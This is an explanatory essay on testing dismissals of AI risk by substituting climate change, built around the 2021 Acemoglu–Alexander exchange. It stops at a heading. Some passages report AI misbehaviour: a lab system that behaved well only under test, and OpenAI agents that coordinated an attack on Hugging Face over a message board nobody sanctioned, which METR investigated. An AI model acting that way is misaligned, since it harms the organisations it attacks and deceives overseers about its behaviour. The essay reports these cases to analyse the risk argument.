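# Can the same argument dismiss both climate change and AI risk? How to test an argument for being too general

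## What the objection says and where it comes from

AI risk is the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Many people think it deserves little or no attention because, for example, earlier predictions of disaster failed, or the people warning about it have something to gain. Defenders of the concern often reply by pointing to climate change, which is also largely a forecast of future harm. Several of the usual reasons for ignoring AI risk would also be reasons for ignoring climate change. Most people would reject those reasons in the climate case, so the defenders conclude that the reasons must be flawed. Critics respond that the two cases differ, or that an argument can apply to many subjects and still be good.

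An exchange in July 2021 between the economist Daron Acemoglu and the blogger Scott Alexander contains the whole dispute in a small space.

### The exchange of July 2021

Acemoglu, who teaches at MIT and later shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, wrote an opinion article for the Washington Post, mostly about harm that AI already does. According to MIT News, he wanted oversight of AI because it was already affecting the labour market, criminal justice and democratic politics. Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Acemoglu answered that we should be afraid, "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now".

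He then wrote that almost all progress in AI so far had come on narrow tasks and had little to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the whole range of human intellectual work. He added that nothing in current AI came close to true reasoning. After discussing unemployment and state surveillance, he concluded that people should recognise the harm AI was already doing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

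Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, which was read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) on 29 July. He summarized the article's argument this way: some people say AI might be dangerous in the future, but AI is dangerous now, so it can't be dangerous in the future. He then applied the same reasoning to climate change, imagining a writer who grants that people have predicted mass famine and global instability by 2100, points out that climate change is adding to hurricanes and wildfires today, and concludes that nobody needs to worry about the famine. His economic example was that because the Dow fell 0.5% yesterday, we should stop worrying about a future collapse. In his view, the article's only argument against fearing superintelligence was that AI does bad things now.

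That last complaint goes a little too far. Acemoglu's remark about narrow progress is a weak reason to think superintelligence is far off, but it is a reason, and Alexander's climate version has no equivalent. Any careful reconstruction of the argument has to include that premise.

The newspaper article may also be a poor guide to what Acemoglu thinks. In *Harms of AI*, a working paper from the same year, Acemoglu (2021) conceded that there was no conclusive evidence that the costs he described were imminent or substantial, but he thought they were worth understanding before they became hard or impossible to reverse. He was writing about the power of corporations and governments over workers and citizens, but somebody worried about superintelligence could make the same argument. On the premise about reasoning, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal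 democracy share the same crisis* that Acemoglu said only a person with their "head in the sand" could now call AI a stochastic parrot, a system that strings plausible words together without understanding. He was still very worried about where the technology was heading.

### The parts of the objection

A *dismissal* is an argument that a concern deserves little or no attention. Acemoglu's closing line makes his article a dismissal of superintelligence. The *argument form* is what remains when a blank replaces the subject, which here is roughly "___ is doing harm now, so nobody need worry about the greater harm that ___ might do later." A *comparison case* is a second subject put in the blank to test whether the conclusion is still acceptable. Alexander tried two, the climate and the economy. His reply is a *parity objection*, an argument that the dismissal must be faulty because the same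 form would dismiss a concern known to be justified.

The dismissal argues that because AI is doing harm now, nobody need worry about what it might do later. Climate change is a counterexample, because it is also doing harm now and people do need to worry about what it might do later. Present harm alone therefore doesn't guarantee the conclusion. Anyone who still wants to draw that conclusion about AI needs a further premise that is true of AI and false of climate change. Such a premise states a *relevant difference* between the two cases, which explains why the argument works for one and not for the other.

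A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought there was such a difference and proposed another comparison case. Suppose someone says we should worry about the near-term climate harm from not investing in new energy technology, rather than about fusion research turning the planet into a fireball. That sounds sensible. The commenter argued that planetary-scale AI risk is more like the fireball than the famine, because it is a supposition whose likelihood nobody has determined. The result of the test therefore depends a good deal on who picks the comparison case and why.

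Alexander also ran a comparison in the opposite direction, against concern about present-day AI. Electricity put lamplighters out of work, powers surveillance cameras, and gave propagandists radio and television, so most of the charges against narrow AI would apply to electricity as well. He wasn't sure this made the charges wrong, since some oversight of electricity might also have been a good idea. But he thought superintelligence differed from electricity in a relevant way that supports concern. People have always misused tools, but a superintelligence would be a new kind of actor whose ethics people only partly control.

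Besides the parity objection, Alexander's reply included a *targeted criticism*, which denies one stated claim and says what evidence would settle it. Acemoglu had written that firms which increase their AI adoption by 1 percent reduce their hiring by about 1 percent, and had linked to a paper of his own. Alexander checked the paper. It did report that establishments exposed to AI were cutting hiring in non-AI positions, but it found no discernible relationship between AI exposure and employment or wage growth across occupations or industries. The climate substitution doesn't require this kind of checking, because it would count against the inference even if every figure in the article were right.

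Some of Alexander's readers thought he had answered a weak version of the argument. In their version, public interest in AI is limited and the nearer harms are bigger, so those harms should get the interest. The next day, in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander granted that this version potentially made sense, then argued against it. Their version adds a premise about limited public interest, which changes the argument's form, so anyone testing it has to redo the substitution.

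### Proving too much and the fully general counterargument

Parity objections are much older than AI. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury defined God as that than which nothing greater can be thought. He argued that even a person who denies God has this idea in his understanding, and that existing in reality as well is greater than existing in the understanding alone. If God existed only in the understanding, one could think of something greater, which the definition rules out. Anselm concluded that God must exist in reality too.

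In *Pro Insipiente* ("On Behalf of the Fool"), Gaunilo applied the steps of Anselm's argument to an island more excellent than all other lands. You understand the description, so the island exists in your understanding. It is more excellent to exist in reality too, so the island must exist, or else any real land would surpass it. Gaunilo wrote that if a man offered him this as a proof, he would either assume the man was joking or wonder which of them was the greater fool. According to teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame, his point is that if Anselm's argument is any good, an equally good one establishes that the greatest imaginable island exists.

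This objection charges that the argument *proves too much*, meaning that the same reasoning, if accepted, would also establish something false. The island example shows that Anselm's proof has a fault, but not which step contains it. Anselm could still respond by explaining why islands are different. According to the encyclopedia entry *Gaunilo (fl. 11th century)*, he asserted more than once that the island example fails but never explained why. He might have said that any island could be improved by adding another beach, so "the greatest conceivable island" describes nothing. Whether or not that reply succeeds, it is the right kind of reply because it identifies a relevant difference.

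A *fully general counterargument* is one that its user can turn against any conclusion he dislikes, whatever the evidence. The phrase comes from "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People", an April 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and one of the early theorists of AI risk. Yudkowsky had told an acquaintance about research on how people who are good at arguing use the skill to defend what they already believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without identifying a flaw in what he had said. A participant in a later discussion of the essay, *Seq Rerun Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, observed that knowledge of mathematics is much harder to abuse in this way than knowledge of biases, because there is always some bias that looks as if it might apply to an opponent, and onlookers will find the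 accusation plausible even when it is false.

We can state the problem precisely with the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is "my opponent is wrong" and the evidence is "I can think of a bias he might have". If I could think of one 95% of the time whether he is wrong or right, the ratio would be 1, and finding a bias would not change the odds that he is wrong. If I could think of one 80% of the time when he is wrong and 40% of the time when he is right, the ratio would be 2, and finding a bias would double those odds.

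An argument can apply to many subjects without having a ratio of 1. "Most predicted catastrophes never came" is one example. It uses a *base rate*, the share of cases of a given kind that turn out a given way, before anyone considers the particulars of a single case. A base rate comes from a *reference class*, the set of past cases that somebody has counted. If those cases had gone differently, the rate would be different, so the argument depends on evidence.

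People confuse proving too much with being fully general, but Acemoglu's argument, in Alexander's version, has only the first fault. It proves too much because it also dismisses future famine. It is not fully general, because nobody could use it against worry about an asteroid strike when no asteroid is doing any harm now. An accusation of bias, by contrast, works just as well on asteroids as on the climate. Somebody who offers that accusation as proof that his opponent is wrong is also proving too much, because people with biases believe plenty of true things. One false conclusion is enough to show that an argument proves too much, but showing that it is fully general requires evidence that its user would have had it available even if the facts had pointed the other way.

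### The two concerns

Substituting climate change into the argument won't persuade someone who thinks climate change is nothing to worry about, because they will accept the conclusion about famine. So we need to establish what the climate concern is, and whether the AI concern is the same kind of claim.

The mainstream climate claim comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The *Headline Statements* from its latest synthesis report, published in 2023, state that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming and that the surface temperature in 2011–2020 was 1.1°C above its 1850–1900 level. The panel has high confidence that this warming already affects weather extremes in every region and has led to widespread losses and damage. It has very high confidence that the losses escalate with every further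 increment of warming, and it projects long-term impacts up to several times those observed so far. Carbon Brief's *IPCC wraps up its most in-depth assessment of climate change* reports that the synthesis projects warming of about 3.2°C by 2100 under the policies in place at the end of 2021. The *Headline Statements* warn of abrupt and irreversible changes but do not forecast human extinction.

For AI the nearest equivalent is a report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel that over 30 countries and international organisations nominated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous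 operation. That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. For risks from future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Experts' views on the likelihood vary widely, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays from the report. (Acemoglu is among its senior advisers, though a disclaimer warns against reading the text as any individual's opinion.)

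It takes further argument to get from loss of control to extinction, but public discussion tends to blur the two. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that insiders quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that some of them mean extinction while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both answer "10%" may therefore disagree widely about how likely extinction is.

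### What a refuted dismissal leaves open

Even if Alexander was right and Acemoglu's inference is worthless, it does not follow that anyone should worry about superintelligence. Drawing that conclusion would be an *argument from fallacy*, which infers that a conclusion is false because somebody argued for it badly. Showing that this dismissal of AI risk is unsound does not show that AI risk deserves attention, because it might deserve little attention for some other reason.

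Showing that an argument proves too much does not show that its conclusion is false. Gaunilo, a Benedictine monk, was not recommending atheism when he attacked a proof of God's existence. Henry Coppée's *Elements of Rhetoric* (1850) contains an uglier example. Coppée argued that if slavery is evil because it puts masters in a position to beat slaves to death, then marriage and parenthood are evil too, since they also put some people in a position to do violence to others. This has some force as a criticism of that one argument, but slavery was still evil, and there were better arguments to show it.

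Alexander mostly kept the two questions apart. He said he was not claiming that everyone had to be concerned, and his positive case, about a new kind of actor whose ethics people only partly control, does not depend on anything Acemoglu wrote. He also thought that when leading experts are frightened, a critic should investigate before mocking them. Their fear is a reason to investigate, but a fairly weak reason to believe them. A reader who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% before reading Acemoglu in the Washington Post, and who then accepts the climate substitution, should return to 2% and would need evidence about AI to go higher.

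## How to test an argument by putting climate change in its place

Alexander's climate version of Acemoglu's argument was three sentences long. That was enough for a blog post, but a quick substitution can easily misstate an argument or leave out something its author relied on. A more careful version of the test has six steps:

1. Write out the premises and the conclusion, in the author's own words where possible.
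2. Add any premise that the author needs but did not state.
3. Replace the subject with a blank wherever it appears.
4. Put climate change in the blank.
5. Check whether the premises are true of climate change.
6. Ask whether the conclusion about climate change is acceptable.

Philosophers call this refutation by logical analogy. *Logical Analogies* (Govier, 1985) describes it as duplicating the core of an argument while varying whatever is not essential to it. In one of Govier's examples, Penelope Leach, a British doctor, responds to people who thought group care acceptable for toddlers because toddlers adapt to it. Leach asked them to imagine a thirteen-year-old who has to cook for and look after her younger siblings because their mother has died. That girl will adapt too, but nobody thinks this proves that running a household is good for thirteen-year-olds. So the fact that a child adapts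 to something is not enough to show that it is good for the child.

### The test on a short argument

Here is the argument in the short version that Alexander attacked:

- AI is doing harm now.
- Therefore, nobody need worry about greater harm from AI later.

A premise has to connect these two lines. The obvious candidate is "if something is doing harm now, nobody need worry about greater harm from it later". Hardly anybody would say that publicly, so it helps to write it down. Sometimes the test can stop here. Juthe (2008), in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, borrows an example from the logician Edward Damer, in which a man calls a performance of Mahler terrible because the orchestra did not play it as the composer intended. He assumes that no performance can be good if it departs from the composer's intentions. Damer thought the man might well withdraw the argument once somebody stated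 that assumption plainly.

Suppose that the author doesn't withdraw it. With the connecting premise added and the subject removed, the argument becomes:

- ___ is doing harm now.
- If something is doing harm now, nobody need worry about greater harm from it later.
- Therefore, nobody need worry about greater harm from ___ later.

If we put climate change in the blank, the first line is true, but the conclusion that nobody needs to worry about the larger impacts the IPCC projects for later is false.

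A valid argument cannot have true premises and a false conclusion, as Lander University's logic notes explain. The climate argument above is valid and its conclusion is false, so at least one of its premises must be false. "Climate change is doing harm now" is true, so the false premise must be the connecting one. That premise is about "something" rather than AI or the climate, so it is the same sentence in both arguments, and it is false in both.

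If someone leaves out the connecting premise, the climate argument has one true premise and a false conclusion. So the step from present harm to not worrying, which is also in the AI argument, is unreliable.

In a third version of the argument, the author could say that the connecting premise was only ever about AI, as in "if AI is doing harm now, nobody need worry about greater harm from AI later". Substituting climate change for AI produces a different premise, which is false. The premise about AI might still be true, but the author now needs to identify a relevant difference between the two cases.

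The fifth step, checking the premises, is easy to skip because the conclusion about climate change is obviously bad. Suppose somebody argues that nobody need worry about a technology because it has never harmed anyone. The climate version concludes that nobody need worry about climate change, but its premise, that climate change has never harmed anyone, is false. Good reasoning can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion, so this substitution is no evidence against the original argument.

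### Why the test does not locate the fault

The short argument has two premises, and one of them is plainly true of climate change, so the fault was easy to find. In a longer argument, the fault can be very hard to find, even when everyone can see that something is wrong.

Juthe gives a good example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who was discussing an argument for God that Henry Sidgwick had set out but did not endorse. The first premise is that I always have most reason to do what will make me happiest in the long run. The second is that I also always have most reason to do what morality requires. The third is that without some moral government of the universe, these two would sometimes conflict. The conclusion is that the universe must have a moral government, meaning a god or something like one.

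Mackie compared this to a general who reasons as follows. If the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, our army will be wiped out unless we withdraw. We must not let the army be wiped out. We must not withdraw either, because that would let down our allies. Therefore the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength.

The general has obviously made a mistake, and Sidgwick's argument for God seems to contain the same one, but it is much harder to say what the mistake is. Juthe thinks both arguments depend on the unstated premise that facts about what it is rational to do can settle what the world is like. He also thinks Mackie's comparison would show that Sidgwick's argument contains an error even if nobody ever identified that premise.

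Acemoglu's critics and defenders don't always have the same conclusion in mind. Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten ended in a prediction (AI can't be dangerous later), while Acemoglu's article ended in advice (stop worrying). Present harm is no evidence that future harm won't happen, but it could be part of a reason to work on the present harm first if time is short. A critic who tests only the prediction will find a fault that may not be in what Acemoglu wrote. The first step uses the author's own words because a small change to a conclusion can make it much easier to refute.

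### How much of the argument to keep

The third step, replacing the subject with a blank, involves the hardest decision in the procedure: how much of the argument to blank out. Each choice gives the argument a different form. If you blank out all the content, every argument has the form "some premises, therefore a conclusion", and you could use any bad argument to refute every good one.

Govier illustrates the problem with a simple argument: Joe is sad, and Peter is sad, therefore Joe is sad and Peter is sad. This is clearly valid. It has the form "one statement, another statement, therefore a third statement", but so does this argument: Paris is in France, cats are mammals, therefore the moon is made of cheese. The cheese argument has true premises and a false conclusion, but it doesn't refute the argument about Joe and Peter. It has the same number of statements but lacks the feature that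 made the original work, which is that the conclusion only repeats the premises.

There is no mechanical rule for choosing which features to keep. Govier thinks we have to understand how an argument is supposed to work before we can write down its form, whether we use logical symbols or a parallel case. Juthe disagrees with her about what makes two arguments parallel. He thinks they need not share a logical form, only parts that correspond one to one in the respects that decide whether the argument succeeds. He points to Mackie's general, whose reasoning is plainly invalid, whereas Sidgwick's looks valid on its stated premises. I don't think this disagreement matters much for somebody running the test, because on either account you have to decide which features the argument depends on, and a defender of the argument can challenge your decision.

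A workable rule is to keep every feature of the argument that the author relies on. People most often break it when one person says that the danger from AI is exaggerated and another answers that people say the same about climate change. This substitution is too coarse because it keeps only the claim that a danger is exaggerated and drops all the reasons for it. You could give the same answer to somebody who says that people exaggerate the danger of being hit by a meteorite on the way to work, even though that person would be right.

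The substitution in Alexander's post is much better than this because it keeps a reason, which is that the thing is already doing harm. If Acemoglu had relied only on that reason, the climate version would be fair.

The form can also keep too much detail from the original argument. If it has to mention software, only software fits the blank, and nobody can compare AI with anything else. Juthe describes opponents who answer every parallel with "that's not the same thing", which is always true because two different subjects always differ somehow. A difference matters only if the argument would be weaker without the feature that one subject has and the other lacks. Acemoglu's argument would be weaker if AI were already good at general reasoning, so the form has to keep the claim about reasoning. It can leave out silicon, because the argument would be just as strong if computers ran on something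 else.

Leaving out one fact can make an argument too general. As Govier relates, the writer Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, because nearly all heroin addicts had started with marijuana. A philosopher named Heidelberger replied that nearly all heroin addicts had started by drinking water. The reply works against the argument Podhoretz printed, which relied only on what addicts had done earlier. But people who never touch heroin also drink water, and many of them have never smoked marijuana. Suppose that 90% of heroin addicts and 30% of everyone else had smoked it. Marijuana use would then be three times as common among addicts, while water drinking would be equally common in both groups. Podhoretz could have improved his argument by adding those figures, and the water version would no longer have matched it. He still would not have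 proved that marijuana was the cause.

The drug argument is inductive, meaning that its premises are meant to make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Pima Open's *Refutation by Analogy*, a textbook chapter, notes that judging an inductive argument depends more on its content than on its form. Most arguments about AI risk are inductive too. Substituting climate change into one of these arguments shows that its reasons are not enough by themselves, though they might still give the conclusion some support.

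### Acemoglu's argument with its other premises

Acemoglu (2021), in *The AI we should fear is already here*, relied on more than present harm. A fairer reconstruction of his article would be:

- AI is already doing harm to workers, to the justice system and to democratic politics.
- Almost all progress in AI so far has been on narrow tasks and has little to do with AGI.
- Present AI does nothing close to true reasoning.
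- (Unstated) If a thing's present form has little to do with the form people fear, nobody need worry about the feared form yet.
- Therefore, people should recognise the harm that AI is doing now and stop worrying about superintelligence.

The unstated premise is my guess at what connects his remarks on narrow progress to his advice. Alexander's readers supplied a different premise, about limited public interest. Acemoglu (2024) gives their reading some support when he complains, in *The AI safety debate is all wrong*, that the debate focuses far too much on catastrophic risks from AGI.

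Substituting climate change into the version in the list turns the second line into "almost all the warming so far has little to do with the warming that people fear by 2100". This is false, because the feared warming is more of the same warming, from the same causes. A reader, Eugene Norman, made roughly this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. He objected that later climate change is present climate change accelerated, whereas narrow AI need not lead to superintelligence. His objection is correct to the extent that a premise fails on substitution, so Alexander's comparison with famine does not refute the longer argument.

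That doesn't mean the longer argument is safe. Climate change can do several kinds of harm, and some of them are not just larger versions of what is happening now. Consider the collapse of an ice sheet, which would raise the sea by metres over a very long time and which nobody could reverse on any timescale that matters to us. The argument would then go:

- Climate change is already doing harm, through heatwaves, floods and fires.
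- Almost none of that harm has much to do with the collapse of an ice sheet.
- Nothing that has happened to the ice so far comes close to a collapse.
- (Unstated) If a thing's present form has little to do with the form people fear, nobody need worry about the feared form yet.
- Therefore, people should recognise the harm that climate change is doing now and stop worrying about ice sheets.

The three stated premises are at least roughly true, but the conclusion is still unacceptable, so the fault lies in the unstated premise. A harm can be quite unlike anything that has happened so far and still deserve attention now, particularly if people can't undo it once it starts. Substituting climate change is much fairer than substituting famine, because it keeps the gap between present and feared harm that Acemoglu relied on.

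Acemoglu's defenders have at least two decent answers. They could say that physicists understand how warming melts ice, while nobody has a comparable account of how narrow AI would turn into superintelligence. Or they could say that AGI is so far away that worrying about it now can't do any good. Both answers add claims that were not in the article, and both are more useful than the original argument because somebody could investigate them.

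The longer argument has another problem, which a comparison with climate change would not have revealed. In 2021, Acemoglu wrote that AI was "not even that good" at tasks such as language comprehension and problem-solving. According to Fortune (2026), he now thinks that frontier models are making genuine advances in comprehension and coding, and even in scientific and mathematical discovery. To make the same argument now, he would have to drop or heavily rewrite the premise about reasoning. Substitution tests whether a set of reasons would support a conclusion, but checking whether those reasons are true of AI takes evidence about AI itself.

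### Companions in guilt

Moral philosophers have debated this kind of argument for years. They call it a companions-in-guilt argument because it defends a criticised view by pointing out that a respectable view has the same supposed fault.

Companions in guilt arguments usually defend morality. Suppose a philosopher says that there are no moral facts because people disagree so widely about what is right. Christopher Cowie's survey *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* gives the reply that people also disagree widely about religion, and yet God either exists or does not. If disagreement doesn't rule out a fact about God's existence, it is not clear why it should rule out moral facts.

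Cowie assesses these arguments by asking whether the companion shares the feature that was the basis for objecting to morality, and how much we would lose by giving the companion up. Similarly, Juthe says the strength of parallel arguments in general depends on how clearly the two arguments are parallel, and how clearly the parallel's premises are true and its conclusion false.

Climate change is a popular choice of companion because most readers of a newspaper column on AI will not want to give up worrying about it. A companion that people are willing to give up makes a weaker test. Cowie notes that philosophers who reject moral facts are likely to be happy to reject facts about what is good for a person's own wellbeing too, so telling them that their argument rules out both achieves little. Similarly, someone testing a dismissal of AI risk could choose worry about hostile aliens as the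 companion, but most people would readily give that up.

A good companion should also be easier to judge than the thing it defends. One of the best-known companions for morality is the idea that evidence gives us reasons to believe things, whatever we want. Critics answer that reasons for belief are more like the rules of chess, which bind only people who are playing. Cowie thinks we would have to resolve difficult questions about probability and the nature of belief to settle whether the critics are right. He concludes that this companion does not give the defence of morality the secure basis it was meant to provide. Climate change is easier to judge because the IPCC has assessed the evidence for it at great length, so most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether AI risk resembles it in the right way.

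Lillehammer (2019), in *Companions in guilt*, separates companions-in-guilt arguments by analogy from those by entailment. Alexander's was an argument by analogy. An argument by entailment doesn't require the two cases to resemble each other. Somebody might dismiss AI risk because the case for it relies on expert judgement, which he holds is never evidence of anything. He must then also reject the IPCC's confidence ratings, because when the panel says that it has "high confidence" in a finding, it is reporting the judgement of experts. He can't avoid this by replying that AI and the climate are very different, because his principle covers both. He has to narrow the principle, perhaps to experts who have no good record of prediction, and then defend the narrower version.

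### Do people run such tests on their own arguments?

The evidence suggests that people are not very good at this unless something prompts them to do it. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) describes an experiment in which people with strong views on capital punishment read studies of whether it deters murder. People tend to judge such studies more harshly when the results contradict their views. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The second instruction reduced the bias more.

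That instruction is very close to the substitution test. It keeps a study's method fixed and changes the result, much as the test keeps the reasoning fixed and changes the subject. People who want to be fair seem to do better when they follow a specific procedure than when they only resolve to be fair. But the experiment dealt with how people judge evidence, so it only indirectly supports a test of arguments.

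In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche and colleagues (2016) tested whether people judge their own arguments more critically when they think someone else wrote them. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down arguments for their answers. Later they evaluated arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's, but one was their own. Some participants noticed. Of those who did not, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong, so they weren't just being hostile to strangers. Many could have seen what was wrong with their argument all along, but did so only when they thought it was someone else's. Putting climate change in the blank might help for a similar reason, since it makes your own argument look like one you would expect from an opponent. As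 far as I can tell, this is plausible, but the experiments didn't establish it.

Climate communicators already use this kind of analysis against people who deny climate science. In *Deconstructing Climate Misinformation to Identify Reasoning Errors*, Cook, Ellerton and Kinkead (2018) wrote out the premises of 42 common denialist claims, including the unstated ones, and found fallacies in all 42. A typical claim of this sort is that the climate changed naturally in the past, so people can't be changing it now. One could answer that the same reasoning would show that people can't start wildfires, since wildfires also happened before there were people.

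In *Effective Strategies for Rebutting Science Denialism in Public Discussions*, Schmid and Betsch (2019) tested how replies to science deniers affect an audience. They ran six experiments with 1,773 participants, who followed discussions in which somebody argued against, for example, vaccination. Leaving the denier unanswered had the worst effect on the audience. Correcting the facts helped, and so did exposing the technique, for instance by pointing out that the denier was demanding a level of safety that no medicine could reach. Doing both was no better than doing one. These results may not apply to parallel arguments, because exposing a technique means naming the fault, whereas a parallel argument shows the fault in another case and leaves the audience to recognise it.

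There is also some evidence that parallel arguments can hurt the person who uses them. Juthe describes research by Bryan Whaley that compared two versions of a speech in favour of limited whaling. One version claimed that banning all whaling because some species are threatened is like giving up pork because one breed of pig is dying out. The other only pointed out that some whales are not threatened. Audiences judged the speaker who made the pig comparison to be less ethical and less competent. Juthe thinks this happens when the comparison also makes the opponent look stupid, and he advises against examples that are too ridiculous, even when they are logically sound. Alexander's summary of Acemoglu, which ends with "QED!", probably runs this risk.

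Juthe's alternative is to state the principle behind an argument and then offer the comparison as a counterexample to it. His example is a Swedish newspaper editorial about government surveillance, which asked readers why they lock the door when they use the toilet. A supporter of surveillance can easily reply that toilets and the internet are very different. Replying is harder if the critic first says, "You are assuming that people with nothing to hide should not mind being watched", and then mentions the toilet door, because the supporter now has to produce a better principle. Similarly, a critic of the short argument about AI could say that it assumes present harm makes later harm not worth worrying about, and give climate change as a counterexample. Anyone who thinks AI is different would then have to state the principle they do accept.

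## How to judge whether a difference between the two cases matters

Eugene Norman objected to the famine comparison, arguing that narrow AI, unlike present climate change, need not lead to what people fear. He also made the stronger claim, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, that narrow AI won't lead to superintelligence, because algorithms don't become self-aware.

If we add this stronger claim to the short dismissal, we get:

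- AI is doing harm now.
- Narrow AI will not lead to superintelligence.
- Therefore, nobody need worry about superintelligence.

The argument would be just as good without its first line. Norman could have made it even if AI had never harmed anyone. So he has offered a different reason for not worrying, a forecast about where AI research leads, and hasn't repaired the inference from present harm.

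Norman's weaker claim, that narrow AI might not lead to superintelligence, isn't enough to support the conclusion. Parents worry about a child playing beside a busy road even though a car might not hit the child. The stronger claim would be enough if it were true, but Norman supported it only with the remark about self-awareness. Alexander replied that computers without self-awareness already beat people at chess and Go. He recalled the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's comment that asking whether a computer can think is like asking whether a submarine can swim. A submarine can fire a nuclear missile at you whether or not it truly swims.

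Alexander also disputed the gap between narrow and general AI. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and then learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. It could not have learned to invent rockets, so it was neither completely narrow nor completely general. He expected learning systems to become more general gradually, although he thought motivation and attention might require a breakthrough. Whoever is right, the argument is now about how AI works and no longer involves climate change.

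### Writing the difference into the argument

A difference between the two cases rescues a dismissal only if the conclusion still follows when you add that difference as a premise, and the premise is true.

For example, people have lived through heatwaves, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. This difference is real, but it doesn't justify dismissing AI risk. If we add it to the dismissal, the argument becomes "nobody has ever seen a superintelligence, so nobody needs to worry about one". The same reasoning would have dismissed the atomic bomb in 1940, when nobody had seen one and physicists were right to worry.

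The quickest way to check whether a difference is enough is usually to find a third case that shares it. The atomic bomb is the third case here because it is like AI in the respect the critic says is important. A difference that fails this check may still justify a more modest conclusion, such as "we should be less sure about AI than about the climate".

Critics of the comparison usually point to the physical mechanism behind climate change, the measured warming trend, the quantitative models, or the agreement among climate scientists.

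### A known physical mechanism

Carbon dioxide absorbs heat that the Earth would otherwise radiate into space, and physicists measured this in the laboratory in the nineteenth century. The proposed route to an AI catastrophe is much less settled, and people dispute each step: developers train AI systems by rewarding success, training might produce systems with aims nobody intended, and sufficiently capable systems might resist correction.

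Evidence about the early steps has grown since 2021, when Alexander's example was a laboratory system that learned to recognise when it was in a test, behaved well there, and went back to its faulty behaviour afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the case for the evaluation group METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. The agents had coordinated the hack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had sanctioned.

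This was an attack on a real company, so critics can no longer say that AI systems misbehave only in thought experiments and toy models. It was still very far from permanent loss of control, let alone extinction. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, reports that some people played it down as a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off. That would limit what we can learn from the incident about systems with their guardrails on.

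The incident also did not establish what causes such behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to find out whether it comes from particular training runs, and whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. Climate scientists answered the equivalent questions about carbon dioxide long ago.

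The incident's likelihood ratio determines how much it should change anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose a reader gives an AI catastrophe a 2% chance. She thinks an incident like this was 90% likely by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and 45% likely if it isn't. The ratio is 2, so her estimate should rise to about 4%. I made these numbers up, but they show how an alarming event can be evidence for a catastrophe and still leave it unlikely.

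So the difference in mechanism is real. The restated dismissal is that nobody need worry about AI because nobody knows how it would cause a catastrophe. But doctors described the first AIDS patients in 1981, about two years before virologists identified the virus, and it would have been absurd not to worry until then. A critic can answer that those doctors already had dying patients. This is a good answer, but it relies on a second difference, that AI has not yet caused any catastrophe to study.

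### A measured trend

No instrument measures AI risk the way thermometers measure global warming. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay mostly sympathetic to the comparison, concedes that warming is objectively measurable, unlike AI capabilities and especially AI risks.

This claim is too strong for capabilities. Researchers test AI systems and record how the scores change, and Bengio and colleagues found that systems were improving in several areas relevant to loss of control. Alexander described turning such measurements into a forecast by estimating how capable computers were in each past decade, drawing a line through the estimates, and seeing when it reaches human level. In 2021 the answer was usually around the middle of this century. He admitted it was very hard to define "capable" well enough to do this.

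A rising graph of AI capabilities bears on Norman's forecast because it is some evidence that narrow systems are becoming less narrow, but it doesn't measure risk. The essay on climate lessons points out that nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to escape human control. The graph can rise for years without showing how near that point is, or whether it exists.

The climate record doesn't contain a line between safe and dangerous warming either. According to the campaigner's notes, many people came to see the 1.5°C target as a cliff edge, although the science pointed to many separate thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. But scientists can at least say that each further tenth of a degree makes the damage worse.

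The restated dismissal would be that nobody can plot the risk of an AI catastrophe over time, so nobody needs to worry about it. Full-scale nuclear war is a counterexample. It has never happened, so there are no past cases to plot, yet hardly anyone thinks governments should ignore it. Without a measured trend, people should be suspicious of any precise probability, including a low one.

### Published models

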